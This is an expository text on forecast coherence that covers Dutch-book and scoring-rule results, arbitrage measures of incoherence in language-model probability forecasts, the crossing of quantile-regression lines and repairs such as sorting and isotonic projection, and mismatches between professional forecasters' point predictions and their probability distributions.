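Predd and colleagues proved a parallel result that involves no betting. It covers any continuous proper scoring rule that scores each event and adds up the scores. Under such a rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty whatever happens, and no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the result, the coherent forecast (0.7, 0.7) beats the crossed one for every possible delivery date. The penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.18 if the delivery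 arrives within 30 days, from 1.06 to 0.58 if it arrives in the next ten, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it comes later. This happens because (0.7, 0.7) is the nearest point of the triangle to the crossed forecast, and moving from outside a triangle to its nearest point brings a forecast closer to all three corners. A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), examines when a coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one.

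### The same contradiction in pinball loss

Crossed quantiles also have a higher pinball loss than necessary. Swapping the model's two numbers, so that 30 days becomes the median and 40 days the 90th percentile, would lower the total loss.

| Delivery arrives on | Total loss with crossed quantiles | Total loss after the swap | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 |
| Day 35 | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 | 4 |
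| Day 50 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 4 |

The swap saves 4 whatever the delivery date. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) proves the general rule. If the lower level τ₁ has the value q₁, the higher level τ₂ has the value q₂, and q₁ is larger than q₂, then

saving = (τ₂ − τ₁) × (q₁ − q₂).

Swapping the two values reduces the total loss by (τ₂ − τ₁)(q₁ − q₂), which here is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the outcome y is above both values, the total loss is τ₁(y − q₁) + τ₂(y − q₂) before the swap and τ₁(y − q₂) + τ₂(y − q₁) after it. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels y and leaves the formula. The outcome also cancels when it lies between the two values or below both.

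The saving is the total gain from making the crossing bet at every point between the two quantiles. A 90th percentile of 30 implies at least a 90% chance of delivery by day 35, while a median of 40 implies at most a 50% chance. A bettor can therefore sell a 35-day ticket for $0.90 and buy it back for $0.50. The same trade works from day 30 to day 40, so the total gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The betting profit therefore depends only on the quantile levels, while the pinball saving also depends on how far apart the values are. With a median of 104 and a 90th percentile of 100, the bettor is guaranteed $0.20 per dollar staked, and the pinball saving is 1.6. If the 90th percentile were 10, the profit would be the same, but the pinball saving would be 37.6. Careless rounding could explain a gap of 4 but hardly one of 94, so the pinball saving is the better guide to how serious a crossing is. However,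 it is in the units of the forecast, so it has to be rescaled before forecasts in days can be compared with forecasts in dollars.

Sorting crossed quantiles always lowers their total pinball loss if every level counts equally, because sorting can be done by swapping crossed pairs and each swap lowers the total. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) shows that this guarantee can fail when some levels count more than others. Suppose the model gives day 40 as the median and day 30 as the 90th percentile, and the delivery arrives on day 50. If the median's loss counts three times as much as the 90th percentile's, swapping the two raises the weighted total from 33 to 39, because 40 was the better median.

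### Finding the largest guaranteed profit

With two events, the best bets are easy to find by eye. For longer lists, Andrews and Sarkar use a linear program, a standard calculation that finds the best value of a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. They first divide the possible outcomes into the smallest cells that the events can tell apart. For the delivery, these are the three rows of the betting table. The program then looks for the stakes with the highest profit in their worst cell:

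arbitrage profit = largest value, over all stakes, of the smallest value, over all cells j, of the sum of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in cell j and 0 if it doesn't. The sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1. Without that cap, a bettor with any guaranteed profit could double it by doubling every stake.

The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is the largest change to any one probability. Suppose an opponent picks a probability distribution over the cells to keep the bettor's expected profit low. By the minimax theorem, the profit is the same whichever of them moves first. If the opponent does, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under that distribution, which gives an expected profit equal to that gap. The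 opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent forecast. For the crossed delivery quantiles, that forecast is (0.7, 0.7). It changes each probability by 0.2, which matches the profit of $0.20 per dollar.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example with three stock-market forecasts. A model put a 40.00% chance on a fall of up to one standard deviation, a 38.33% chance on a rise of less than one, and an 81.67% chance on one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys bets on the first two outcomes and sells an equal-sized bet on the third is guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. Changing each of the three probabilities by 1.1 percentage points would remove the contradiction.

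### What Andrews and Sarkar found

Andrews and Sarkar applied this measure to 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. Each model received a stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The ranges came from four bins, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These bins combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones, and the model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session. The study collected 365,100 answers across 15 models and many variations of the prompt.

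The average guaranteed profit ran from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for most of their further experiments partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials, so its results probably understate the problem. Even so, its answers allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision allows a profit of at most 0.005%.

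Random variation between sessions also explains little of the incoherence, at least for GPT-OSS-120B. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions, and averaging the repetitions reduced its incoherence only modestly.

The more coherent models were also more accurate. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

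Part of that correlation probably arises because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the shape of the curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the models' range. When no model can predict the outcome, differences in score come largely from how far each model's probabilities deviate from sensible base rates, and a model whose probabilities deviate differently on related questions is also incoherent. Memorization may also have contributed. Some of the models had training data from after the sample period, and a model that had memorized a stock's return would be both accurate and coherent.

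#### Linked questions and extra detail

Incoherence rose when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, first separately and then with 16 joint events added, such as both stocks falling sharply. Adding the joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the basic test. Because more events also give a bettor more possible bets, the researchers also compared sets of eight events each. Sets in which the joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events still produced more profit than sets in which they didn't. The difference was 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for the same stock on two days.

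Changing the prompt affected coherence even when the events stayed the same. The model was more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each bin, but much less coherent when it had to count those returns itself, use the proportions as a starting point and then apply judgment. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. The headline may have been useful, but a model that reads it in 14 separate sessions can weight it differently each time.

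Irrelevant remarks had some of the largest effects, raising incoherence up to tenfold. The worst were a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a statement of optimism about the stock. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70% also made the answers significantly less coherent.

Putting all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced it, but pairing more loosely related events increased it. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently make its numbers consistent when given the whole set, but a user who asks one question at a time doesn't benefit from this.

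### An earlier measure and its link to accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already used a betting profit to measure incoherence, but they tested ten separate rules instead of everything coherence implies. They also use a logarithmic market maker, under which each purchase raises the price, whereas in Andrews and Sarkar's version the price of a ticket stays the same however many the bettor buys. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices.

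For the crossed delivery quantiles, the bettor does best by moving both tickets to a price of 0.75, which guarantees a profit of 0.22. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. A bettor could make about 0.01 from a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

Their measure penalizes contradictions more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, which matters for outer percentiles. The guaranteed profit is 0.010 if a 60th percentile is below the median, and 0.057 if a 99th percentile is below an 89th. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 in both cases because each pair of levels is ten points apart.

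Paleka and colleagues also propose a frequentist measure that allows for noise. It compares the forecaster with one that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event happened. Such a forecaster would contradict itself slightly by chance. The measure gives the size of a contradiction in standard deviations of this chance error and counts anything beyond 2.58 as a violation. The contradiction in the crossed delivery forecast measures almost 14 standard deviations.

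The researchers tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles. The answers were known, so they could compare each model's violations with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for three of the ten rules, using the arbitrage measure. A positive correlation means that forecasters with more violations tended to be less accurate.

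| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than another event that it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Crossed quantiles break the second rule, since delivery within 30 days implies delivery within 40. Consistency with this rule was only a moderate guide to accuracy on the website questions and a weak one on the news questions. Consistency with the rule about conditional probabilities was the best guide on both. With the frequentist measure, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. Some of the correlation reflects general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also caution that they tested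 too few forecasters to be sure that the pattern would hold for later models.

One experiment tested whether making a model more consistent would also make it more accurate. A system asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its answer with the bettor's corrected price. After four rounds of correction for the rule about opposites, violations of that rule on the news questions fell from 43% to 9%, but violations of a rule about two events both happening rose from 20% to 65%, and accuracy didn't reliably improve.

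This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees that some coherent forecast has a better total score for a set of events, but not a better score for each event. If the delivery arrives within 30 days, changing the forecast from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.7) worsens the score of the first probability but improves the score of the second by more. A system that keeps only one corrected answer from each set can miss that improvement.

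Training a model for accuracy may improve its consistency more than training it for consistency improves its accuracy. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues that rewarded a model for correct forecasts, not for consistency. The training also reduced the model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency tests.

### Applying the measure to quantiles

Both studies collected probabilities of events, not quantiles or numerical best guesses, so their results don't carry over directly. De Finetti's theorem and the linear program still apply, because every stated quantile implies the probability of an event.

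A list of quantiles can be incoherent in fewer ways than the probabilities of the 14 stock-market events, which had to add up correctly in many combinations. If a quantity has no fixed limits, its quantiles are incoherent only when they cross, meaning that a higher level has a lower value. Probabilities can also be off by any small amount, while the profit from crossed quantiles can take only certain values, set by the gaps between levels. If a model gives the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, the closest levels are 15 points apart, so the smallest possible profit from a crossing is 0.075 per unit staked. An average profit of 0.002, like that of GPT-OSS-120B, would then mean crossings in fewer than 3% of forecasts.

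The nearest evidence on crossing comes from pairs of events in which one implies the other, so the implied event must be at least as probable. The reasoning model o1-mini broke this rule in 27% of Paleka and colleagues' website pairs and 18% of their news pairs. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) reports a similar test on uncertain claims about history, science and other subjects. GPT-4o gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original in only 66% of pairs, and a more general version a higher one in 74%. Ties counted as failures, so actual reversals were rarer than the failure rates of 34% and 26%. The two probabilities in such pairs can be nearly equal, so a small error can reverse them. A median and a 90th percentile are 40 percentage points apart, so they should cross less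 often, especially when the model writes both in one answer. Neither study tested this inference.

A best guess can have a price too, if it is a mean. A forecaster who gives 35 days as the mean wait for a permit should think $35 a fair price for a contract that pays $1 for each day of the wait. The permit percentiles of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 days allow no mean below 39.5, and a bettor can turn that gap into a Dutch book. The bettor buys the contract for $35 and sells the forecaster these tickets at the forecaster's own probabilities:

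| Ticket pays if the wait is longer than | Payment | Stated probability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $20 | 90% | $18.00 |
| 30 days | $10 | 75% | $7.50 |
| 40 days | $10 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 60 days | $20 | 25% | $5.00 |
| 100 days | $40 | 10% | $4.00 |
| Total | | | $39.50 |

If the wait is 50 days, for instance, the bettor collects $50 on the contract and pays out $40 on the tickets. The bettor never pays out more on the tickets than the contract brings in, and so keeps at least $4.50. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows that the link between betting and scoring also holds for forecasts of quantities. Under a broad class of strictly proper scores, forecasts avoid a sure loss exactly when no rival forecasts score better in every outcome.

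If the permit forecaster means both 35 and 40 days as medians, the arbitrage measure is zero even though the two conflict. A bettor can sell a 35-day ticket and buy a 40-day ticket for $0.50 each. This trade costs nothing and pays $1 if the decision comes after day 35 but by day 40. Otherwise it pays nothing, so it doesn't guarantee a profit. An examiner can expose the conflict by also asking for the chance of a decision in those five days, because any answer above zero creates a guaranteed profit.

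If the best guess is a mode, the bettor has even less basis for guaranteeing the model a loss, because the mode of a continuous quantity isn't the fair price of any bet.

### Objections to the betting measure

The threat of losing money can't be what is wrong with incoherence. A language model that gives a probability isn't offering to bet. Philosophers have raised the same objection about people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts. An incoherent person can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and the same incoherent prices would guarantee the person a profit if the bookmaker took the other side of every bet.

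The usual reply, which goes back to de Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is that the bets only reveal an inconsistency that was already there. The forecaster has in effect given two prices for the same thing. The scoring results support this reply because they involve no bookmaker. Crossed delivery quantiles add 4 points of pinball loss whether or not anyone bets. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat their profits as a measure of incoherence rather than money anyone could earn.

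A subtler objection is that incoherence can be reasonable when the logic is hard. Someone who can't tell whether a complicated statement is a logical truth may sensibly give it a 50% chance, even though coherence requires 100% if it is one. This could excuse some failures on questions with many linked events, but hardly crossed quantiles, since a delivery within 30 days is obviously also within 40.

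It may also be unclear whose beliefs are being tested, because coherence applies to a single forecaster and a model's answers can change with the role a prompt assigns it. Andrews therefore suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing only the answers it gives in that role. If those answers change when a question is reworded, the model is still incoherent, because a coherent forecaster would give the same probability for either wording.

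Forecasters who are confidently wrong can also score well on this measure, like the one who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes several of their checks, including the one about opposites. More varied questions would reveal the inconsistency, because three candidates can't each have a 50% chance of winning the same election. The stock-market forecaster's error can be detected only by comparing the predictions with outcomes, so Andrews recommends using coherence alongside measures of accuracy. Coherence and accuracy are correlated in the models tested so far, but that correlation could disappear if developers trained models to pass coherence tests, since a model could learn to give answers that are consistent but no better informed.

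Finally, adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. A model that answers 50 questions may therefore look less coherent than one that answers 10, even if both are equally prone to contradict themselves. To avoid this, Andrews and Sarkar compare models on identical events and hold the number of events fixed when they test the effect of logical links. Comparisons of quantiles must match the levels as well as the number of questions. A model that gives 23 percentiles has many more pairs that could cross than one that gives three, but its neighbouring levels are closer together, so most of its crossings would produce smaller profits.

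## Crossing quantiles in fitted models and how they are repaired

Statisticians found crossed quantiles in formulas fitted to data long before language models existed. A formula has no beliefs to misreport, so these crossings show that ordinary error can produce a contradiction. Statisticians also developed several repairs, and forecasting software now makes similar corrections to language models' answers. Testers need to know about these corrections because they hide the original contradiction.

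### Why separately fitted lines cross

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It estimates how a quantile depends on other information, such as how the 90th percentile of delivery time depends on distance. In the linear version, which *A nonparametric approach for quantile regression* describes as the traditional one, each level has its own intercept and slope:

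quantile at level τ = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ) × distance

For each quantile level τ, a computer finds the intercept and slope that minimize the total pinball loss over past deliveries. It fits the line for the 90th percentile without using the line already fitted for the median, so the two lines can cross.

Suppose a supplier has records of 11 deliveries over 100 km and 11 over 200 km. At each distance, the median is the sixth-fastest delivery and the 90th percentile is the second-slowest. Because the data cover only two distances, the best-fitting line for each percentile passes through that percentile at both distances. The supplier then extends the lines to longer distances.

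| Distance | Median (days) | 90th percentile (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km (from the records) | 10 | 30 |
| 200 km (from the records) | 16 | 32 |
| 600 km (from the lines) | 40 | 40 |
| 800 km (from the lines) | 52 | 44 |

The lines meet at 600 km, and beyond that the 90th percentile is below the median. A single delivery can cause this. Suppose snow delayed the second-slowest 100 km delivery, which would otherwise have taken 24 days and still been the second-slowest. Without the snow, the 90th percentile line would have risen by 8 days per 100 km instead of 2, and it would have stayed above the median line at every longer distance.

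Fitted quantile lines can't be in the wrong order at the average distance in the data. Each line has the lowest possible loss at its own level, so swapping the two can't reduce their total loss. A swap would lower the loss where the lines are crossed and raise it where they are in order, in both cases in proportion to the gap between them. Averaged over all the deliveries, the 90th percentile line must therefore be at least as high as the median line. For straight lines, the average gap equals the gap at the average distance, which here is 18 days at 150 km. Crossings appear away from the middle of the data, often where the supplier has few or no records.

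More data usually reduces crossing, but not always. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2010), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish crossing caused by estimation error from crossing caused by a badly chosen formula. If the true quantiles follow curves and the formula allows only straight lines, the best-fitting lines can cross however many deliveries the supplier records. They suggest testing for this by comparing the crossed estimates with a corrected version. If the corrected version lies outside the margin of sampling error around the original estimates, the formula is probably wrong.

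One test of the repair used the earnings of 11,637 American men, 2,461 of them Vietnam veterans. Some higher percentiles of earnings had lower estimated values than the percentiles below them, especially among the veterans, the smaller group. For the non-veterans, the corrected estimates stayed within the margin of error, so sampling error probably caused the crossing.

### Sorting and isotonic projection

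The simplest repair is to sort the crossed values and assign them to the levels in increasing order. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this rearrangement and explain it as a simulation that repeatedly picks a level at random between 0 and 100% and records the crossed curve's value at that level. The percentiles of the recorded values are in order, as they are for any collection of numbers, and they match the sorted curve.

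Sorting a crossed curve also never moves it farther from the true quantiles, whether the distance is measured by the average absolute error, the average squared error or the largest single error. This holds for any amount of data and any method of estimation. For example, suppose two true quantiles are 30 and 40 and the estimates are 60 and 40. Sorting swaps the estimates, which changes the errors from 30 and 0 to 10 and 20. The total absolute error stays at 30, but the total squared error falls from 900 to 500 and the largest error from 30 to 20.

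Isotonic projection instead finds the ordered list closest to the crossed one, measured by total squared change. The pool-adjacent-violators procedure computes this by moving up the crossed list. Whenever a value is lower than the one before, the procedure replaces both with their average. If the next value is lower than that average, it is averaged in too.

Suppose the true percentiles of the wait for a permit are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 days, as in the earlier example, and a fitted model gives 20, 60, 40, 44 and 100. Isotonic projection first averages 60 and 40 to get 50. The next value, 44, is below 50, so the projection averages 60, 40 and 44 to get 48. The last value, 100, is above 48 and stays the same.

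| Percentile | True value | Crossed estimate | After sorting | After isotonic projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 25th | 30 | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| 50th | 40 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| 75th | 60 | 44 | 60 | 48 |
| 90th | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total absolute error | | 46 | 14 | 38 |
| Total squared error | | 1,156 | 116 | 532 |

The guarantee for sorting applies to the list as a whole, not to each percentile. The crossed list had the correct median, but sorting raised that median by 4 days.

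Isotonic projection replaces a crossing with a flat stretch. Here the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles all become 48, which implies at least a 50% chance of a wait of exactly 48 days. That is possible but hard to believe. Projection would be more accurate than sorting if the true values were close together. If they were 46, 48 and 50, the three projected values would be off by a total of 4 days and the sorted ones by 20. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend sorting for quantiles because true quantiles usually rise steeply enough for sorting to work better.

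Sorting and isotonic projection often differ little in practice. In 5,000 simulated data sets modelled on the earnings data, sorting reduced the largest error in the veterans' quantiles by 14% on average, and isotonic projection by 13%.

### Building the order into the model

Other methods prevent crossings. One assumes that every quantile equals a central value plus a fixed multiple of a spread, with larger multiples for higher levels. The quantiles then stay in order as long as the spread is positive. But this forces the distribution to have the same shape at every distance, and Chernozhukov and colleagues note that many data sets don't fit that assumption.

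Joint estimation is more flexible. It fits all the lines at once, minimizing the total pinball loss while keeping the lines in order over a chosen range. Bondell, Reich and Wang proposed a method of this kind in 2010. For straight lines that depend only on distance, checking the order at the two ends of the range is enough. If the 90th percentile line is above the median line at both 100 km and 800 km, it is above it everywhere in between.

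Keeping the lines in order makes at least one of them fit the records less well, because each of the supplier's original lines was the best fit at its own level. The median line may also shift because of the delivery held up by snow, whereas ordinary median regression would have given the same line whether that delivery took 24 days or 30. The lines stay in order only within the chosen range, since any two lines that aren't parallel meet somewhere.

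A model can also predict the lowest quantile and then the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. The permit forecast would become a starting value of 20 days followed by gaps of 10, 10, 20 and 40. If the model can produce only gaps of zero or more, the quantiles cannot cross.

*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with sorting, using a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the distribution of an Airbnb listing's prices over time from its description and the prices of eight similar listings. They added 99 special tokens to the input, one for each percentile, and a fitted formula converted the model's internal state at each token into a price, so the model didn't write the percentiles as text. This design doesn't guarantee that the predicted prices increase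 from one percentile to the next.

| Method | Average percentage error | Skill score (higher is better) | Width of the 95% interval, as a percentage of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26.55 | 0.468 | 3.55 |
| Non-negative gaps | 26.51 | 0.475 | 7.16 |
| Sorting afterwards | 26.35 | 0.470 | 3.55 |

The percentage error is an average over the nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. The skill score measures how well the whole distribution performs relative to a forecast that gives every listing the same distribution.

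Sorting had the lowest error, but only by 0.2 percentage points. Some improvement was to be expected, because sorting can't increase the total absolute error over the 99 percentiles. The small gain suggests that crossings in the unconstrained model were rare or slight.

Predicting gaps had a much larger effect, doubling the width of the intervals, possibly because many true gaps were close to zero. A predicted gap can't be negative, so errors on these gaps are mostly overestimates, which add up across 98 gaps. This method also had the best skill score, so the wider intervals weren't clearly worse.

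These results are about numbers computed from a model's internal state, and written percentiles may behave differently. Zhu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older commercial model, to write nine percentiles for how quickly programming questions would be answered. Its average error was 145%, compared with 84% for their trained version of Qwen3-4B. Claude's upper percentiles tended to be too low, an error that can occur without any crossing.

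### When sorting spoils calibration

*Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) studies the quantile tracker, a simple method that revises a quantile forecast after every outcome. The tracker raises its next forecast if the outcome is above the stated quantile and lowers it otherwise. The step sizes depend on the quantile level. A tracker for the 75th percentile might go up by 6 or down by 2, so the steps balance when three outcomes in four are at or below the forecast. Each tracker is calibrated in the long run as long as the forecasting errors stay within some limit.

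Quantile estimates often cross when each has a separate tracker. Ding and colleagues ran a tracker for each of 23 percentiles on 15 teams' weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states. On average, at least one pair of percentiles crossed in 87% of weeks.

Ding and colleagues proved that sorting the quantiles each week to fix crossings can destroy their calibration. Their proof uses a repeating cycle of eight steps. In the version below, which could describe a temperature in degrees, the median moves up or down by 4 and the 75th percentile moves up by 6 or down by 2.

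| Step | Outcome | Median forecast | 75th percentile forecast | Outcome at or below the median? | Outcome at or below the 75th percentile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −10 | 4 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | −10 | 0 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | −10 | −4 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0 | −8 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | −4 | 2 | No | Yes |

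After step 8, both forecasts return to 0 and the cycle starts again. The outcome is at or below the median forecast in four of the eight steps and at or below the 75th percentile forecast in six, so both are perfectly calibrated.

The forecasts cross only at step 3. Sorting them makes the median 4 and the 75th percentile 8, which reverses the last two entries in that row. The median then covers the outcome at three of the eight steps (37.5%), and the 75th percentile at seven (87.5%). Isotonic projection changes both forecasts to 6, which leaves the median's coverage at 50% but, like sorting, raises the 75th percentile's to 87.5%.

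This doesn't conflict with the guarantee for sorting, which concerns distance from the true quantiles. Sorting even lowers the total pinball loss at step 3, from 2.25 to 1.25. The trackers are calibrated because their errors cancel out over time, but they don't adjust when sorting changes some of the forecasts.

Ding and colleagues' own method restores that response. It keeps a private list of forecasts that may cross and publishes the isotonic projection of the list. It then adjusts the private list according to whether the published values covered the outcome. They proved that the published forecasts are ordered and, in the long run, calibrated, again provided that errors stay within some limit. On the COVID-19 forecasts, the method brought most teams' calibration error close to zero with little change in pinball loss. The guarantee no longer holds if neighbouring quantiles must be a minimum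 distance apart, for example to prevent ties.

### How forecasting software handles disordered percentiles

The forecasting website Metaculus has a software package, forecasting-tools, that processes forecasts written by language models and rejects percentiles with tied values. Its issue tracker records an automated run that produced the error "Percentiles must be in strictly increasing order" after a forecast gave 0% for several percentiles in a row.

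The rule catches every crossing, but it also rejects some coherent forecasts. One of the developers' test cases comes from a question about how many nations had joined a treaty, where the answer was obviously 12. The forecast gave 12 for all six percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. This is coherent when one whole number is almost certain, and the Hubverse check described earlier would accept it.

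The software accepts forecasts with repeated values by moving those values slightly apart. At one point, this processing put most of the probability on 11 instead of 12, and the developers had to correct it. An examiner who saw only the processed forecast would have blamed the model for an error caused by the software.

### What a repair does to the evidence

A sorted list of percentiles looks the same whether or not the original was crossed, so a tester has to keep the model's raw answers, including any that the software rejected. If a program asks the model again after each rejection, every accepted forecast will be in order, and the measured rate of crossing will be zero however often the model contradicted itself. A model that can only state non-negative gaps between percentiles will never produce a crossing, so the absence of crossings is no evidence of its consistency.

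If the raw answers are available, the size of the repair can measure the contradiction. Isotonic projection moves the crossed permit percentiles by a total of 24 days, and sorting moves them by 40. The projection is the more natural measure because it finds the nearest ordered list, much as the arbitrage profit gives the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. Its total is in days, so to compare different questions the tester must divide it by some measure of spread. Dividing by the 80 days between the 10th and 90th percentiles gives 0.3. If those two percentiles are crossed or equal, the tester needs a scale from outside the forecast, such as the spread of past outcomes.

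None of these repairs resolves a conflict between the percentiles and the best guess. The original permit forecast of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 days was already in order, so every method leaves it unchanged. A stated mean of 35 days is still impossible, because those percentiles require a mean of at least 39.5. Either the mean or the percentiles would have to change, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which is wrong.

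A forecasting system can repair crossed quantiles without checking that its point forecast agrees with them. *KReF* (Zhang and Su, 2026) describes a system that forecasts from similar past episodes. It corrects its quantiles using the errors of earlier forecasts and applies isotonic projection if the corrections make them cross. Its point forecast remains the weighted mean of the past episodes. If the corrections raised every quantile by 10, the point forecast would not change and could fall outside the system's own interval.

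A repair can create or hide a disagreement between the best guess and the median. Suppose a model gives the crossed percentiles of 20, 60, 40, 44 and 100 days and a best guess of 40, meant as a median. The best guess matches the stated median, but sorting moves the median to 44 and isotonic projection moves it to 48. If the best guess were 48 instead, the projection would hide a real disagreement of 8 days. The best guess should therefore be compared with the percentiles the model actually gave.

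## What professional forecasters do when asked for both

Economists have been asking professional forecasters for both a best guess and a distribution of the same quantity since 1968. Most of the forecasters' point predictions fit their distributions, but the exceptions tend to be more optimistic about the economy than the distributions are. Economists have tested several explanations, and none accounts for the whole pattern.

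### Two questions about the same year

The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects forecasts of the US economy every quarter from university professors and private-sector economists. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey, tells each forecaster last year's gross domestic product (GDP) and asks for a prediction of this year's. It also asks for the probability that GDP growth will fall in each of several intervals, such as 2% to 3%. It asks a similar pair of questions about the price index, which is used to measure inflation. The bank doesn't specify whether the point prediction should be a mean, a median or a mode.

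In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) compared the two kinds of answer, using 3,173 pairs that 116 forecasters gave in surveys from 1992 to 2004. To make the answers comparable, they converted each predicted level into a percentage change. For example, a prediction of $10,300 billion after a year of $10,000 billion means 3% growth.

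The stated probabilities form a histogram, which sets bounds on the mean in the same way as the permit percentiles did earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for inflation:

| Inflation | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 20% |
| 1% to 2% | 20% |
| 2% to 3% | 30% |
| 3% to 4% | 20% |
| 4% to 5% | 10% |

The mean must be between 1.8% and 2.8%. The median is between 2% and 3%, because inflation has a 40% chance of being below 2% and a 70% chance of being below 3%. The histogram alone sets no bounds on the mode, so Engelberg and colleagues assumed that it lies in the interval with the most probability, which here is also 2% to 3%. A point prediction of 1.9% could be the mean but not the median or the mode, and a prediction of 1.5% could not be any of the three.

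### Mismatches that favour good news

The table pools the surveys from all four quarters and shows the percentage of point predictions that fell within, above and below each set of bounds.

| Forecast | Compared with the forecaster's | Within | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Mean | 87.0 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| Growth | Median | 82.7 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Growth | Mode | 88.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Inflation | Mean | 85.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
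| Inflation | Median | 83.6 | 3.7 | 12.7 |
| Inflation | Mode | 86.8 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

When a point prediction didn't fit the forecaster's own mean, it was too high in 73% of cases for growth and too low in 94% of cases for inflation. High growth and low inflation are usually good news, so for both variables, most of the mismatched predictions were more favourable than the forecaster's mean.

Mismatches were most common early in the year, when forecasters were least certain. In the first quarter, 17% of growth predictions couldn't be the forecaster's mean, compared with 6% in the fourth quarter. By the fourth quarter, most of the year was over, and 59% of forecasters put all their probability in one or two intervals, up from 7% in the first.

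Engelberg and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to each histogram to estimate the percentile at which the point prediction fell. About 59% of growth predictions were above the forecaster's median, while 71% of inflation predictions were at or below it. Only 45 of the 3,173 predictions lay outside the range of the fitted curve. Any value within that range is the best guess under some penalty for errors, so almost all the mismatches are contradictions only if the forecaster meant to report a mean, median or mode.

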